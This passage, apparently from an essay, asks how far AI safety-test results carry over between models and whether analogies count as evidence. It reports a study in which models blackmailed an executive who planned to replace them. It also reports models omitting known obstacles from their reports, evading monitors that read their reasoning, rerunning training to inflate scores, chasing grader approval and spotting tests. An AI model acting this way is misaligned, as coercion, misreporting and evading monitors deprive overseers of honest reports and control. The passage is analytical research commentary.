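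The sceptical evidence is narrow too. Owen and Bye compared the models with one paper, Hong's tasks come from one organisation, and neither shows how models would do in AI research generally. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and extend their test. If they used a dozen new papers from different areas, they could see whether progress comes in a sudden jump, as it did in mathematics.

They could also check whether the easily verified parts of research improve first, as the comparison with mathematics implies. OpenAI's figures don't fit this pattern neatly. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is usually easier to check than a judgment about a training run, so something else must also matter, perhaps the difficulty of the tasks.

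### From one model to the next

Every safety test covers particular models, and developers release new ones every few months. Anyone who uses an old test result to judge a new model relies on a generalisation, such as that models with similar designs and training give similar results on the same test. This generalisation is a determination rule, so if it is true, testing one model is enough to predict the behaviour of similar ones.

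We can check it against *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often it tried to blackmail him. They had to alter the scenario for three of the models below, because two often misunderstood it and the other never blackmailed anyone in the original version.

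| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (altered scenario) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (altered scenario) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (altered scenario) |

There is good evidence that models from many developers will *sometimes* do this, but the rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another. Only 13 of the 28 possible pairs in the table have rates within 20 percentage points of each other. Knowing the developer doesn't help much, since OpenAI's three models scored 80, 9 and 1 per cent. Someone who had tested only o4-mini would have been wrongly reassured, and someone who had tested only Claude Opus 4 would have expected too much blackmail from several of the others.

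The models are not entirely independent instances either, because developers train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. A finding that holds for sixteen of them might therefore fail for a model trained very differently.

Successive models from one company are usually more alike than models from different companies, so we might expect findings to carry over better between them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers what OpenAI reported when it replaced GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed about as well as the old one on most tests of alignment, which concern whether a model does what its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the new models were worse at resisting attempts to get round their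 safeguards, and adjusted them. Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 did as well as its recent models or better on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Most results did carry over, but a developer who relied on the old tests would have missed the most important changes.

Models from different companies have shown the same failing. In Owen and Bye's experiment, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though according to their records both recognised that this would inflate their results. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports similar complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is also slight evidence for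 the generalisation about evolution, since training that rewards high scores may produce models that pursue scores.

The hardest step may be inferring how a model behaves in ordinary use from how it behaves in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the same good score can be weaker evidence of good ordinary behaviour in the newer model. Alarming test results can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. The blackmail scenario was artificial and left the model few other options, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. To find out how far test results carry over, developers could run the same tests on old and new models, include some that look like ordinary work, and compare the results with incidents reported by users.

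### Whether such comparisons count as evidence

In January 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett published an essay called "Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies". Barnett accepted that analogies can help to explain an idea to newcomers. But he thought that people constantly mistake them for arguments, and that many analogies give the false impression that they rest on a specific, credible model of AI. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, makes fun of the same habit. Doomimir promises empirical evidence about AI but then cites human evolution, when Simplicia had been hoping for research on how AI training works.

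Barnett is right about bare comparisons. Someone who says only that AI is like a new species, or like electricity, hasn't told us which generalisation to test. But accepting only evidence about AI, as Simplicia seems to want, would be a mistake. That evidence comes from existing models, and most of the arguments are about models that don't exist yet. The blackmail study shows that even inferences from one current model to another can be badly wrong. Maas warned against using comparisons without reflection, but did not propose giving them up.

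A comparison is also easier to judge beside one that points the other way. Evolution suggests that trained minds will have unwelcome aims, while dog breeding suggests that their aims will mostly be acceptable. To choose between them, pessimists and optimists alike have to ask which features of the two processes led to the different results, and whether AI training shares those features.

Both sides also list precedents about warnings in general. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that history is full of catastrophic risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. He answers that it is also full of catastrophes that never came, from the overpopulation Thomas Malthus predicted to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But Shariatmadari adds that a serial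 doom-monger can still be right.

Neither list shows how often such warnings come true, because the people who drew them up chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. The cases also differ in ways that matter for AI. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when companies began adding it to petrol in the 1920s, so that warning rested on an established mechanism. Malthus had a mechanism too, but he underestimated how much more food farmers would learn to grow. Y2K may not belong on the list of false alarms, since programmers around the world spent years fixing the bug before the date arrived, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
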